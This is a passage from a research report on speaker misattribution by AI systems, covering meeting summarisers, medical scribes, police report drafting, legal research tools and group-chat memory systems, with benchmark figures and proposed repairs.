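| Parliamentary | 7–105 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

The parliamentary sessions had by far the most speakers, so the number of speakers isn't what makes a meeting difficult. Members of a parliament speak formally and in a fixed order, whereas designers interrupt one another and change the subject quickly.

The eight parliamentary sessions also allow a comparison among meetings of the same type, since four had between 71 and 105 speakers and the other four had between 7 and 11. GPT-5.2-chat failed more often on the sessions with more speakers (4.2 against 2.5 percent on average), and so did GPT-4.1-mini (11.6 against 7.4), but GPT-4.1 failed less often on them (4.6 against 6.2). Failure rates were not consistently higher with more speakers, though eight sessions are too few to establish whether the number of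 speakers matters.

Failed answers about parliamentary sessions were more likely to be severe failures, meaning a score of 2 or less. For GPT-5.2-chat, 41 percent of failures on parliamentary sessions were severe, compared with 22 percent on product design. Because it failed less often on parliamentary sessions, severe failures were about equally common in both, at roughly 1.4 and 1.5 percent of all answers. The formality of a parliament seems to have mainly reduced this assistant's milder mistakes. The difference in severe failures was larger for GPT-4.1-mini, at about 4 percent of answers on parliamentary sessions and 8 percent on product design.

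### Other models and real group chats

Khairy and colleagues also tested all three assistants and two models from other developers on the 1,047 questions that had caused failures. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 32.4 percent of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 48.2 percent, GPT-4.1 on 58.5 percent, Llama 3.3 on 64.4 percent and GPT-4.1-mini on 76.4 percent. All five models failed on 124 of the questions.

The comparison is biased against the three GPT models, because each question was included only because one of them had failed it. The questions were not selected for Llama 3.3's failures, yet it still failed nearly two thirds of them. Llama 3.3 also wrote the summaries in DIAL-SUMMER, so the rates there may be higher than they would be for a stronger model.

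A newer model doesn't necessarily write more accurate summaries. In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini made an average of 28 claims per meeting, of which 12 were counted as inaccurate, and GPT-5.1 made 40, of which 18 were. The inaccurate share was about the same for both, at 43 and 44 percent. It was this high partly because a true claim could be counted as inaccurate if it was missing from a reference list of facts. GPT-5.1 missed about 1 of 26 reference points, while GPT-4.1-mini missed 5. The results don't count wrong-speaker errors separately, but a summary with more claims usually contains more names and so has more chances to get one wrong.

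There is even less evidence on real group chats. The SAMSum chats are invented and have 2.4 participants on average, and meetings, unlike chats, have an agenda and mostly cover one topic at a time. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that several people use together, describes assistants that misidentified speakers and addressees, credited information to the wrong participant and merged the beliefs of several people. These reports show that the errors occur in group settings, but not how often. There seems to be no published error rate for an ordinary thread of thirty neighbours or colleagues.

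### Which rates can be compared

A rate per summary will be higher than a rate per sentence even if the model is equally accurate. If each of *n* sentences has the same independent chance *e* of containing an error, the chance that the summary contains at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The summaries that Tang and colleagues collected averaged 2.7 sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo made errors in 8.8 percent of the sentences in its interview summaries, so the formula predicts errors in 22 percent of those summaries. The annotators found them in 22.2 percent. By the same formula, a model that gets 1 percent of its attributions wrong will put at least one wrong name in about 10 percent of summaries with 10 attributed claims, and in 26 percent of those with 30.

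DIAL-SUMMER's 20.8 percent and MeetingProbe's 0.6 percent can't be compared, because the first counts summaries in which at least one claim lost its source and the second counts answers that named the wrong person. None of these studies reports an attribution error rate, because that would require counting all the attributed claims, including the correct ones.

Comparisons within a study are safer. MeetingProbe used the same transcripts, search procedure and judge for all three assistants, so the fall from 3.0 to 0.6 percent very probably reflects a real difference between the models, even though the search produced separate questions for each. GPT-4's results can also be compared with those of the older summarisers, because Ferracane and colleagues reused dialogues that earlier researchers had annotated. However, that comparison covers all factual errors, not just misattributed speakers,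 and the annotators were different.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to instruct the model to say who said what. The organisers of the transcription competitions told the summarising model to indicate clearly "who said what, proposed ideas, or took on action items". An instruction alone is unlikely to be enough. Ramnath and colleagues told Llama 3.3 to be faithful and to write sentences with the user or the assistant as the subject, and showed it two examples, but it still dropped the attribution in a fifth of its summaries.

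In 2022, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested several models, one of which had extra information about which words referred to the same person. Its summaries contained factual errors more often than plain BART's. *Capturing Speaker Incorrectness* instead corrected summaries after they were drafted. Its model first identified what kind of speaker correction a draft needed, then rewrote the draft accordingly.

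Another option is to keep the model from combining different speakers' words. The software by He and colleagues that lets people correct speaker labels during a meeting has the model write one short sentence per speaker, using only words from that speaker's turns. This makes speaker swaps less likely, and participants can easily spot any that occur. But the method suits a running display better than minutes, because a sentence such as "Ben disputed Ana's figures" needs words from both speakers.

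A model could also first copy the important passages, each with its speaker label, and then write the summary from that list alone. Ordinary software can check the list by searching for each passage in the transcript and comparing the label. Khairy and colleagues used part of this check for a different purpose. They had a model cite the passage that contradicted each planted error, and exact text matching confirmed that all 239 passages were in the transcripts.

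No one seems to have published a measurement of how much this check would reduce speaker misattribution. The model could still swap names when it turns the list into prose, although readers could compare the prose with the quotations. The check would also miss cases where the model attributes quoted words to the person quoting them, unless the transcript marked where each quotation began and ended.

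## Medical notes, police reports and court documents

Attribution errors in medical notes, police reports and court documents are harder to correct than a wrong name in meeting minutes. Someone who attended the meeting can usually correct the minutes, but people who weren't present may rely on these other records years later. The speaker's role also affects what a sentence means. If a note attributes a patient's statement that "the rash is spreading" to the doctor, readers may mistake the patient's complaint for a medical finding.

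### Medical notes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes the usual process, in which speech recognition produces a transcript with the patient's and clinician's voices separated (diarization), and a language model turns the transcript into a note with four sections. The "subjective" section contains what the patient reports, the "objective" section contains what the clinician observes or measures, and the "assessment" and "plan" sections contain the clinician's conclusions. These sections attribute statements without naming anyone, so if diarization assigns a patient's complaint to the clinician, the note can record a reported symptom as the clinician's finding.

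*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, describes two other errors of this kind. A scribe can record a clinician's question as something the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's own. The review warns that these errors are hard to notice because the note still reads naturally.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians in California who used Abridge, a commercial AI scribe. The clinicians described drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient, or that included someone else's chemotherapy order because a nurse had come in to discuss it. One complained that a draft presented the clinician's own diagnosis "as if the patient said it".

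The paper links problems with other people's words to 10 of the 30 clinicians. Most of those interviewed had used the scribe in more than 50 visits, so even an error that was rare among notes could have reached a third of the clinicians. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), physicians also reported speaker recognition errors when several people attended a visit.

When a patient speaks through an interpreter, the note presents the interpreter's version as the patient's own account. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreting errors, such as leaving out a patient's remark about not hearing well. Ten were errors in interpreting the patient and ten in interpreting the clinician. One scribe's notes repeated 8 of the patient's ten and 3 of the clinician's, and the other's repeated 10 and 2. Errors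 in interpreting the patient reached the notes more often, probably because the scribes could use the clinician's original words but depended on the interpreter for the patient's.

### Why audits rarely count wrong speakers

Studies that count scribe errors usually sort them into categories that don't show who was speaking. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, gave recordings of eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes and checked their summaries against transcripts. Four doctors rated each error from 1 to 5 for severity. An average of 4 or more meant the error could at least delay a diagnosis or affect treatment.

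| Error | Share of all errors (%) | Rated 4 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8 | 5.3 |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8.3 | 17.6 |
| Hallucination | 7.8 | 18.8 |

A statement credited to the wrong person would probably count as an inaccuracy or a hallucination. If so, these misattributions made up at most 16 percent of the errors, and their share could be close to zero. Inaccuracies and hallucinations were more than three times as likely as omissions to be severe, but that doesn't establish how severe the misattributions were. The actors played only a clinician and a patient, so the test left out relatives and nurses, whose presence clinicians in Guo and colleagues' study found troublesome. The test used scribes from August 2024 to January 2025.

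In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians filled in a form with four categories: accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and biased language. A physician who found a spouse's transplant recorded in a patient's history would have had to choose one of these, so the results would not show that a speaker mix-up had caused the error.

A larger and newer audit gives a better idea of how often the notes contain serious errors of any kind. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 consultations. A language model searched the notes for errors and flagged 5,898 that seemed important. The same model and one from another developer then tried to refute each one. The 618 errors that remained after this review affected 31.3 percent of the notes.

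Some of these errors presented a patient's account as a clinician's observation. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash, based on what the patient had said. Perfect speaker labels would not necessarily prevent this, because a model can correctly identify the patient as the speaker and still put the description in the wrong section.

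In another consultation, the clinician explicitly retracted a treatment, but two of the scribes recorded it as given. A summary of the residents' thread that keeps the accusation against Lee but drops the retraction makes a similar error.

The 31.3 percent figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the notes again with the same model and evidence, but with a lenient instruction instead of the strict one. The share of suspected errors that the reviewer confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of those notes contained a confirmed error. The strict standard probably undercounts errors, since a physician on the research team checked nine that it had rejected, all rated important, and judged them all genuine. Any future rate of speaker misattribution will need to be reported with the rule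 used to count it. For example, an audit would have to decide whether "rash on left arm" counts as an error when the patient described the rash but the clinician never saw it.

### Police reports

Draft One, a product of the body-camera company Axon, drafts police reports from the audio of an officer's recording. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined public records and manuals to find out how it works (EFF, 2025). The software uses a version of ChatGPT and doesn't process the video. The officer edits the draft, resolves placeholders for missing information, and signs a statement that the report matches their recollection. The officer can then paste the text into the department's records system.

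Without the video, the software can't use it to identify who is speaking. Street encounters probably also have a lot of overlapping speech, which was the biggest obstacle to attributing words to the right speaker in the *MS-Bench* tests. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) warns that transcription errors from unclear audio may compound the language model's own mistakes.

People often say "yeah" to show that they are listening, and EFF asks whether the software might interpret this as agreement or even a confession. EFF raises this as a possible error, not a documented case. If it happened, the software would correctly attribute the "yeah" to the suspect but would present the officer's accusation as the suspect's own statement.

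EFF also asks where a sentence such as "the subject made a threatening gesture" would come from. Since Draft One doesn't use the video, the sentence would have to come from something a person said, the model's guess or the officer's editing. Suppose a neighbour told the officer that the man had raised his fist. If the draft doesn't mention the neighbour, the claim will read as something the officer saw, which a court could treat very differently.

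How often this happens probably can't be measured, because Draft One doesn't keep the first draft. An Axon product manager said at a public discussion that this was deliberate, because the company wanted to avoid "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. But Axon states in a list of frequently asked questions that it securely stores Draft One data, including "report drafts". The two statements may describe different versions of the product. They may also be partly compatible, because the manager said that Axon does store a report if the officer submits it to Axon's own records system. By then the officer has edited the report, so it can't be used to check what the software originally wrote.

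A lawyer who has the recording can still compare it with the final report and find that the report attributes a statement to the wrong person. Without the first draft, the lawyer can't establish whether the software or the officer made the mistake. The difference matters to the officer, who might be punished for lying but not for overlooking a software error. The lack of a first draft also makes the software harder to evaluate, since a final report with no errors could mean that the draft was accurate or that the officer corrected it.

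Axon says that officers must fill in the blanks before they can copy or submit the text, that the default settings limit Draft One to minor incidents and charges, and that the report's audit trail records its use. According to EFF, officers can quickly delete the blanks, and on at least three occasions a bug let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports. Even if the blanks work as intended, an officer could fill in every one correctly and not notice that the draft attributes a witness's sentence to the suspect.

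EFF found that the software's audit logs record when an officer requests a draft and signs the statement, but not what the officer changed. Some departments can't identify which reports involved the software. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a searchable disclosure in each report.

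The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, avoided the problem by refusing all police narratives written with AI assistance. In July 2025, California legislators were considering a narrower rule, SB 524, which would require departments to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. Keeping drafts would let researchers count wrong attributions and see how many the officers corrected, though it would not prevent the errors.

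### Legal research tools

A court opinion usually summarises both sides' arguments and the lower courts' rulings before giving its own conclusion, called the holding. Only the holding can bind later courts, so a lawyer who cites a losing argument as the holding misstates the law and sometimes states the opposite of it.

*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, found speaker misattribution in the answers of legal research tools. The researchers put 202 questions to three commercial tools that retrieve legal documents before answering, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. About a third of the answers from Westlaw's tool were hallucinations, as were more than one in six from each of the other two, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI.

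These rates cover all kinds of false statement, so they are not rates for naming the wrong speaker. But of the ten Westlaw errors that the study describes in detail, five credit a court with a position that belonged to someone else:

| Case | What Westlaw credited to the court | Whose position it was |
|---|---|---|
| *Bragg v. Linden Research* | Users of an online game have full intellectual property protection for what they create | The defendant, the game's owner |
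| *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* | A section of federal law is unconstitutional | The defendant, whose argument the court rejected |
| *Chizmar v. Mackie* | People can't recover losses for emotional damage without physical injury | The trial court, which the Alaska Supreme Court reversed |
| *Doo v. Packwood* | A ban on opening a grocery store in a building may be unenforceable | The trial court, which the appeal court reversed |
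| *Washington Legal Foundation v. Legal Foundation of Washington* | Using the interest on clients' money for charity automatically counts as a "taking" of property | A panel of the same court, which a larger group of its judges overruled |

*Bragg* is a clear quoter error. The opinion describes an announcement by the game's owner, but Westlaw's answer attributes the content of the announcement to the court. The passage that Westlaw cited identified the real source, so the search had worked and the model had misread the result. Magesh and colleagues found reasoning errors of this general sort in 61 percent of Westlaw's hallucinations and poor retrieval in 20 percent, though a hallucination could have more than one cause.

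The ten examples are not a random sample, so the five can't be used to estimate a rate. None of the 20 examples in the study's tables, which cover all three tools, involves a dissent presented as the holding. But a tool could plausibly make that mistake in the same way, because if software cuts a long opinion into chunks, a passage from the middle of a dissent may be separated from the heading that identifies it.

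Language models can also confuse one judge with another. When the researchers asked about the opinions of Luther Wilgarten, a fictional judge, one tool offered a real opinion and suggested that Judge Ellis had written it. Judge Brinkema wrote that opinion, and Ellis had made an earlier decision in the same dispute.

All of these citations link to real cases, so checking that a case exists would not reveal the error. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which Magesh and colleagues consider true only in the narrow sense that the linked documents are real. To check who said something, a lawyer has to open the opinion and read enough of the surrounding text to see whether the court is stating its own view.

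The tests took place between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the researchers tested the first, so the rates are too old to apply to the legal tools of late 2026. The comparison with GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database, is still useful. The specialised tools hallucinated less, so retrieval seems to have helped, but it did not stop them from crediting a party's argument to the court.

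### What human review can catch

Doctors, officers and lawyers are responsible for checking these documents before they sign them. The clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed found statements attributed to the wrong speaker and corrected them by hand. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that after a patient described their cancer treatment, cardiologists caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft. The scribe had apparently recorded the patient's account as the cardiologist's advice.

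These reports show that reviewers catch some errors, but the reports can't include errors that nobody noticed. Researchers could measure how many wrong-speaker errors reviewers miss by planting some in drafts.

An experiment from September 2026 gives a reason to doubt reviewers who rely on memory. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a short animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction, which had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. One to two days later, 331 participants returned, read either an accurate or a misleading summary, and answered questions about what they had seen (Neuroscience News, *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory*, 2026).

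Of the participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6 percent remembered the right sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those who read a misleading one. There were only two possible answers, so more than half of the second group chose the sign from the summary over the one they had seen. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 96.6 percent of participants correctly remembered whether the video took place by day or at night, so they hadn't forgotten the whole video.

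Telling people that an AI had written the summary did not protect them, and neither did distrust of AI. *First Impressions* (2026) found something similar when people used AI summaries alongside user reviews. The summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as more influential, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. A warning label on a draft note or report is therefore unlikely to be enough.

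The memory experiment is particularly relevant to Draft One because officers sign a statement that the report matches their recollection. If reading the draft has changed an officer's recollection, it will match the draft even when the draft is wrong. The same could happen to a doctor who reviews the day's notes in the evening and can no longer remember whether the patient or the patient's husband mentioned dizziness.

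The experiment is limited evidence about speaker misattribution because it tested memory of a road sign, not of who said what. The researchers also planted the misleading details themselves, although they used AI-written text to do so. In a separate test, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 20 summaries of the videos, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. An eyewitness would probably notice such a large omission more easily than a changed sign or name.

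SmarterArticles recounts a 1978 experiment by Loftus, Miller and Burns in which misleading information distorted memory more when people received it just before a test than immediately after the event. An officer or doctor who checks a draft straight away may therefore be less likely to be misled by its errors than one who waits two days, but would still be relying on memory.

Comparing a draft with the transcript should work better. An LLM judge that had the transcripts caught nearly all the speaker swaps that Khairy and colleagues planted in answers about meetings. But if the transcript has the wrong speaker label, the draft will match it, and neither a judge nor a human reader can find the error without the recording. Listening to the whole recording would cancel much of the time saved, so a sensible compromise is for the software to link each sentence to its place in the recording and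 for the reviewer to listen to the passages where naming the wrong speaker would do the most harm, such as an admission of guilt or a reported allergy.

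## Assistants that keep a memory of group chats

Medical notes and police reports are usually based on a conversation that someone remembers or recorded, but an assistant in a group chat may answer from notes it made on messages that nobody has reread for months. If a note attributes a message to the wrong person, the answer probably will too.

Developers call the software that makes and searches these notes a memory system. An assistant needs one when the history is too long for its context window, or when rereading all of it for each question would cost too much. Most memory systems are built on the assumption that one person is talking to one assistant, even when they are used in group chats.

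### How a message becomes a stored fact

A language model reads the new messages and extracts short facts, such as "prefers evening meetings". The software compares each fact with those it has already stored, then adds it, uses it to update an older one, or ignores it. It saves the result under a user. When someone asks a question, the software retrieves the facts that match best, and a language model uses them to write an answer.

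In a private chat this works well enough, because nearly every fact concerns the same person. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, point out that existing systems use a person's ID only to separate one store of facts from another. The ID has no influence on what the software extracts or retrieves. These invented examples show what can go wrong in a group:

| What happens in the chat | What the system might store | What goes missing |
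|---|---|---|
| Carla writes that Dev is moving out in June | "Moving out in June", under Carla | Dev, the subject |
| Ana wants to meet on Tuesday, and Ben wants Thursday | "Wants to meet on Thursday" | Ana's view |
| Most people settle on Thursday, but Ana objects | "The group agreed on Thursday" | Ana's objection |

The system files Carla's remark under her own name, an error Owolabi found in existing systems, so a question about her plans gets a false answer. It also drops Ana's preference because it treats Ben's as an update to it. Replacing the old preference would be sensible for a single user, since someone who wanted Tuesday and now wants Thursday has changed their mind, but here the two preferences belong to different people.

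Keeping every statement doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues found that Mem0, a widely used open-source system, correctly answered only 4.7 percent of questions about decisions that had changed. It had stored the new statements beside the outdated ones without taking account of who had made them.

### Four memory systems on SocialMemBench

Owolabi measured these losses on invented chats among groups of 4 to 30 friends, relatives, neighbours or hobbyists. Some of the 1,031 questions are about who expressed a certain view, who dissented from a decision, or what one member knows about another. Members mostly reveal the answers indirectly, through their behaviour or complaints.

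Each memory system processed a chat one session at a time and could not consult the original text afterwards. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers, so the differences in scores come from the information it was given. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| What GPT-4o-mini received | All questions | Who expressed a view |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from Cognee | 0.120 | 0.25 |
| Facts from Mem0 | 0.143 | 0.31 |
| Facts from LangMem | 0.162 | 0.39 |
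| Facts from Graphiti | 0.178 | 0.46 |
| Facts filed by subject | 0.321 | 0.78 |
| Original messages found by search | 0.346 | 0.82 |
| Full text of the chat | 0.370 | 0.75 |

The memory systems seem to lose the information when they store it. All four still scored below the two conditions that used the original text when GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o-mini. Retrieving ten items instead of three raised the message search's score by 0.11, but no memory system gained more than 0.05. Graphiti didn't improve when a stronger model extracted its facts.

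For the fifth row, Owolabi built an experimental system, Subject-Mem, that files each fact under the person it describes rather than the person who typed it. With this small change, it scored 0.78 on questions about who expressed a view, against 0.46 for the best of the four existing systems. Searching the original messages scored 0.82, a difference of about three of the 80 questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence against filing facts under whoever typed them, but weaker evidence that a system should extract facts at all.

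Filing by subject alone would also be risky. In the residents' thread about Lee, the assistant could store "took bribes" under Lee's name with no mention of Ana or the newspaper. Every later answer about Lee could repeat this dropped attribution.

Another experimental system stored explicit links between dissenters and the decisions they opposed. It scored 0.70 on group decisions, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for the four existing systems and 0.66 for the full text. It scored only 0.44 on identifying who expressed a view, so recording dissent did not fix attribution in general.

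Graphiti also merges entries that appear to refer to the same person. In groups of 15 or more, its scores on several kinds of question collapsed, which Owolabi attributes to these mergers. It also scored zero on questions about members who had left, though there were only ten such questions.

### GroupMemBench and keyword search

The SocialMemBench chats average about 6,800 tokens, so an assistant could read them in full without a memory system. GroupMemBench is a more realistic test for a memory system because its workplace conversations average 2.7 million tokens, which is too long for a context window of one million. GPT-5 wrote these conversations, which contain 120,000 messages across four industries.

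Each of the 745 questions comes from a particular member of the group, because the right answer can depend on who is asking. "Token", for example, means a piece of text to someone who works on language models and a login credential to someone who designs systems.

The best memory system, Hindsight, answered 46.0 percent of the questions correctly. BM25, a keyword search that ranks messages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, reached 43.2 percent and beat the other four memory systems. Building BM25's index cost almost nothing, while the more elaborate methods cost between $0.31 and $51.04 per industry.

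These percentages are low partly because the benchmark deliberately includes only questions that a search-based assistant failed to answer. A model drafted the questions and made them harder when the assistant succeeded. A score of 46 percent therefore doesn't mean that an assistant would fail more than half of ordinary questions about a group chat. If anything, this selection should have put simple search at a disadvantage, which makes BM25's second place more impressive.

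Yang and colleagues also checked whether each wrong answer came from missing or misread evidence. Depending on the system, the necessary message was missing for 41 to 79 percent of all questions. For another 7 to 24 percent, the model had the message and still answered wrongly. None of the six question types is specifically about who said something, so the results don't provide a rate of speaker misattribution.

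### Linked facts in EverMemBench

*Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems with models that read all the messages. Its benchmark, EverMemBench, simulates a year of work chats at a company with 170 employees. Each of the five projects has about 10,000 messages spread over several groups.

Some questions need only one fact, while others require the model to link facts. To answer what the person responsible for Task A worked on next, for example, the model has to find out who was responsible and then find that person's next task, which may be in a different group. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

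| Model | One fact, full conversation | Linked facts, full conversation | Linked facts, evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.7 | 26.5 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6 | 2.4 | 98.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9 | 0.0 | 37.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy was 26 percent even with the evidence supplied. The results tables contradict this, listing 26.5 percent as the score with the full conversation.

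Hu and colleagues blame the errors on the difficulty of keeping track of people across groups. Accuracy did fall as the evidence spread out, from 54.5 percent for questions about one group to 33.6 percent for two and 19.7 percent for three, though questions about three groups probably also need more facts. Supplying the evidence raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 26.5 to 88.4 percent, which shows that the model could usually link the facts once it had them. But this also cut the input from hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few passages, so it made the search easier as well as the attribution. It is unknown how many of the model's failures involved the wrong person.

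Whether a memory system helped depended on the model. Across all question types, GPT-4.1-mini improved from 37.4 percent with the full conversation to 42.6 percent with MemOS, the best of four commercial memory services, because it had less to read. Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, fell from 72.6 to 59.3 percent with the same service because it lost details it could have used.

### What newer models changed

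In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues repeated the SocialMemBench test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-luna. Given the full text, the models answered 69.4 and 71.3 percent of the questions correctly. These figures aren't directly comparable with the older score of 0.370, because they count each answer as right or wrong, while the older score gives partial credit. The first and third rows of this table use the partial-credit score for all three models. The questions about who expressed a view appear to be almost all multiple choice, so the two scoring methods should nearly agree on them.

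| | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, all questions | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Full text, who expressed a view | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Mem0, all questions | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Mem0, who expressed a view | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

With the full text, GPT-5.6-luna's overall score was double GPT-4o-mini's. On the 80 questions about who expressed a view, it answered only about six more correctly, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash didn't improve on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini could already match most views to people in a short chat with clear names. Its main weakness was presumably interpreting hints, where the newer models did better. The 0.370 score therefore doesn't show that models can't follow group chats, because it is out of date and mostly measured things other than speaker attribution.

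Mem0's results barely improved with better models, even though the new models also extracted its facts. This supports Owolabi's view that Mem0's design is at fault, although the two studies configured Mem0 differently. Other designs did much better. HippoRAG, which links facts in a graph, scored 0.73 across all questions with GPT-5.6-luna.

The evidence for searching original messages is less consistent. In the rerun, accuracy with a similar search was only 63 and 66 percent on questions about who expressed a view, well below Owolabi's 0.82. The choice of search model may explain the difference.

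GPT-5.6-luna still failed almost all of the 22 questions that ask for every member's position on an issue, such as a parking scheme. It answered one fully correctly with the full text and one with keyword search. A single wrong or missing member is probably enough to fail, but a faithful summary of a discussion also has to report every member's position correctly.

### Storing the speaker and the subject

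Zheng and colleagues designed SpeakerMem-R1, which keeps two kinds of memory. Ordinary software saves every message word for word with its speaker's name. A language model then writes separate records about individual members and about the group. Each record includes the speaker it came from, its subject and a link to the messages that support it.

The model's instructions include the line "WHO SAID IT IS NOT WHO IT BELONGS TO", so Carla's remark about Dev would be stored under Dev, with Carla as the source. The instructions also distinguish "I would rather X", a personal preference, from "X is settled", a group decision. When a fact changes, the system keeps the old record and links a new one to it.

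When someone asks a question, the software searches the messages and the records separately. If the question is about what everybody thinks, it looks up each member in turn and marks those it has nothing for. This keeps talkative members from filling all the search results.

The published rules still have some weaknesses when applied to the residents' thread. Ana's message would become a record about Lee with Ana as its source. There is no separate field for the newspaper, so it is kept only if the model mentions it in the text. Ben's reply poses a more serious problem, because the instructions tell the model to update an existing record when a new message concerns the same matter, and an updated record keeps the old record's source. The retraction could therefore be recorded as Ana's statement, which is a speaker swap. A later step could catch the mistake if it checked the link to Ben's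 message.

Group decisions carry a similar risk. If one person announces "so we agreed", the assistant is instructed to record a decision by the group. The source field preserves who made the announcement, but the record may still attribute agreement to the whole group when one member was only being optimistic.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model to write the records, so that people could run the system on their own hardware. Part of its reward compares the records about each person *p* with a reference set and gives a score *F*(*p*) between 0 and 1. A record with the right words but the wrong speaker or subject earns nothing. The scores combine as

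Φ = 0.8 × (average of all *F*(*p*)) + 0.2 × (lowest *F*(*p*))

If the scores for three people are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.7 but Φ is 0.62. If all three had scored 0.7, Φ would be 0.70. The second term thus penalises a model that does well on the people who talk most but poorly on someone quiet.

After this training, accuracy on 305 questions from chats kept out of the training data rose from 57.4 to 68.2 percent. Accuracy was 71.5 percent when a much larger model wrote the records. The reward had other components, including whether the records helped to answer questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better attribution.

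### Results and limits of SpeakerMem-R1

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly using SpeakerMem-R1, BM25 and, where the chats were short enough, the full text. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it gives the result from the better of two versions of SpeakerMem-R1 on each benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | SpeakerMem-R1 | BM25 | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.2 | 28.6 | 69.4 |
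| SocialMemBench, GPT-5.6-luna | 64.4 | 30.0 | 71.3 |
| GroupMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.9 | 44.6 | – |
| GroupMemBench, GPT-5.6-luna | 42.7 | 46.2 | – |
| EverMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.9 | 52.5 | – |
| EverMemBench, GPT-5.6-luna | 60.0 | 56.3 | – |

BM25's poor showing on SocialMemBench is expected, because Owolabi rejected any question that a keyword search could answer. On GroupMemBench, BM25 beat SpeakerMem-R1 when both used GPT-5.6-luna, partly because SpeakerMem-R1 was worse at declining to answer when the conversation didn't contain the requested fact. It handled 57.6 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 71.9 percent for BM25.

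On questions about who expressed a view, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 90.0 percent with SpeakerMem-R1 and 73.8 percent with the full text. GPT-5.6-luna scored almost the same with both, at 83.8 and 82.5 percent. SpeakerMem-R1's explicit speaker and subject fields seem to help weaker models most, but 80 questions are too few to be sure.

The saved messages contributed more than the records. Removing the messages lowered accuracy on SocialMemBench from 69.2 to 42.6 percent, while removing the records lowered it to 54.8 percent. In a separate experiment, supplying 20 messages instead of 10 added 6 to 9 points. Increasing the number of records per person from four to six sometimes lowered accuracy, possibly because repetitive records distracted the model.

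*Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes T-Mem, a newer system that goes further by leaving the stored conversation unchanged until someone asks a question. T-Mem then finds a few relevant messages by keyword, searches the discussion around the same time, and marks which messages revise earlier ones. It gives the model the retained text with each author's name.

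With GPT-5.5, T-Mem correctly answered 63.1 percent of the GroupMemBench questions and 79.5 percent of those in EverMemBench. Hindsight, which led GroupMemBench in May with 46.0 percent, reached 51.7 percent on it in the same tests. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, so small differences from earlier studies mean little, but memory systems can clearly now score higher than 46 percent on GroupMemBench. Questions about changed decisions were still hard, and T-Mem answered 39.3 percent of them correctly.

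Zheng and colleagues reproduce a public leaderboard that provides the closest comparison with the early EverMemBench results on linked facts. Using GPT-4.1-mini, SpeakerMem-R1 answered 24.1 percent of these questions correctly, and EverOS, from the company behind the benchmark, answered 28.1 percent. The same model scored 2.4 percent when it read the full conversation instead. Good notes therefore brought a weak model roughly level with Gemini 3 Flash reading the full conversation, although both still failed on about three quarters of the questions.

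All three benchmarks use conversations that language models wrote, with a correct name on every message. SpeakerMem-R1 depends on those names being correct. Zheng and colleagues list nicknames, membership changes and messages with no stated audience among its unsolved problems, and all three are common in real group chats.

### Assistants that several people share

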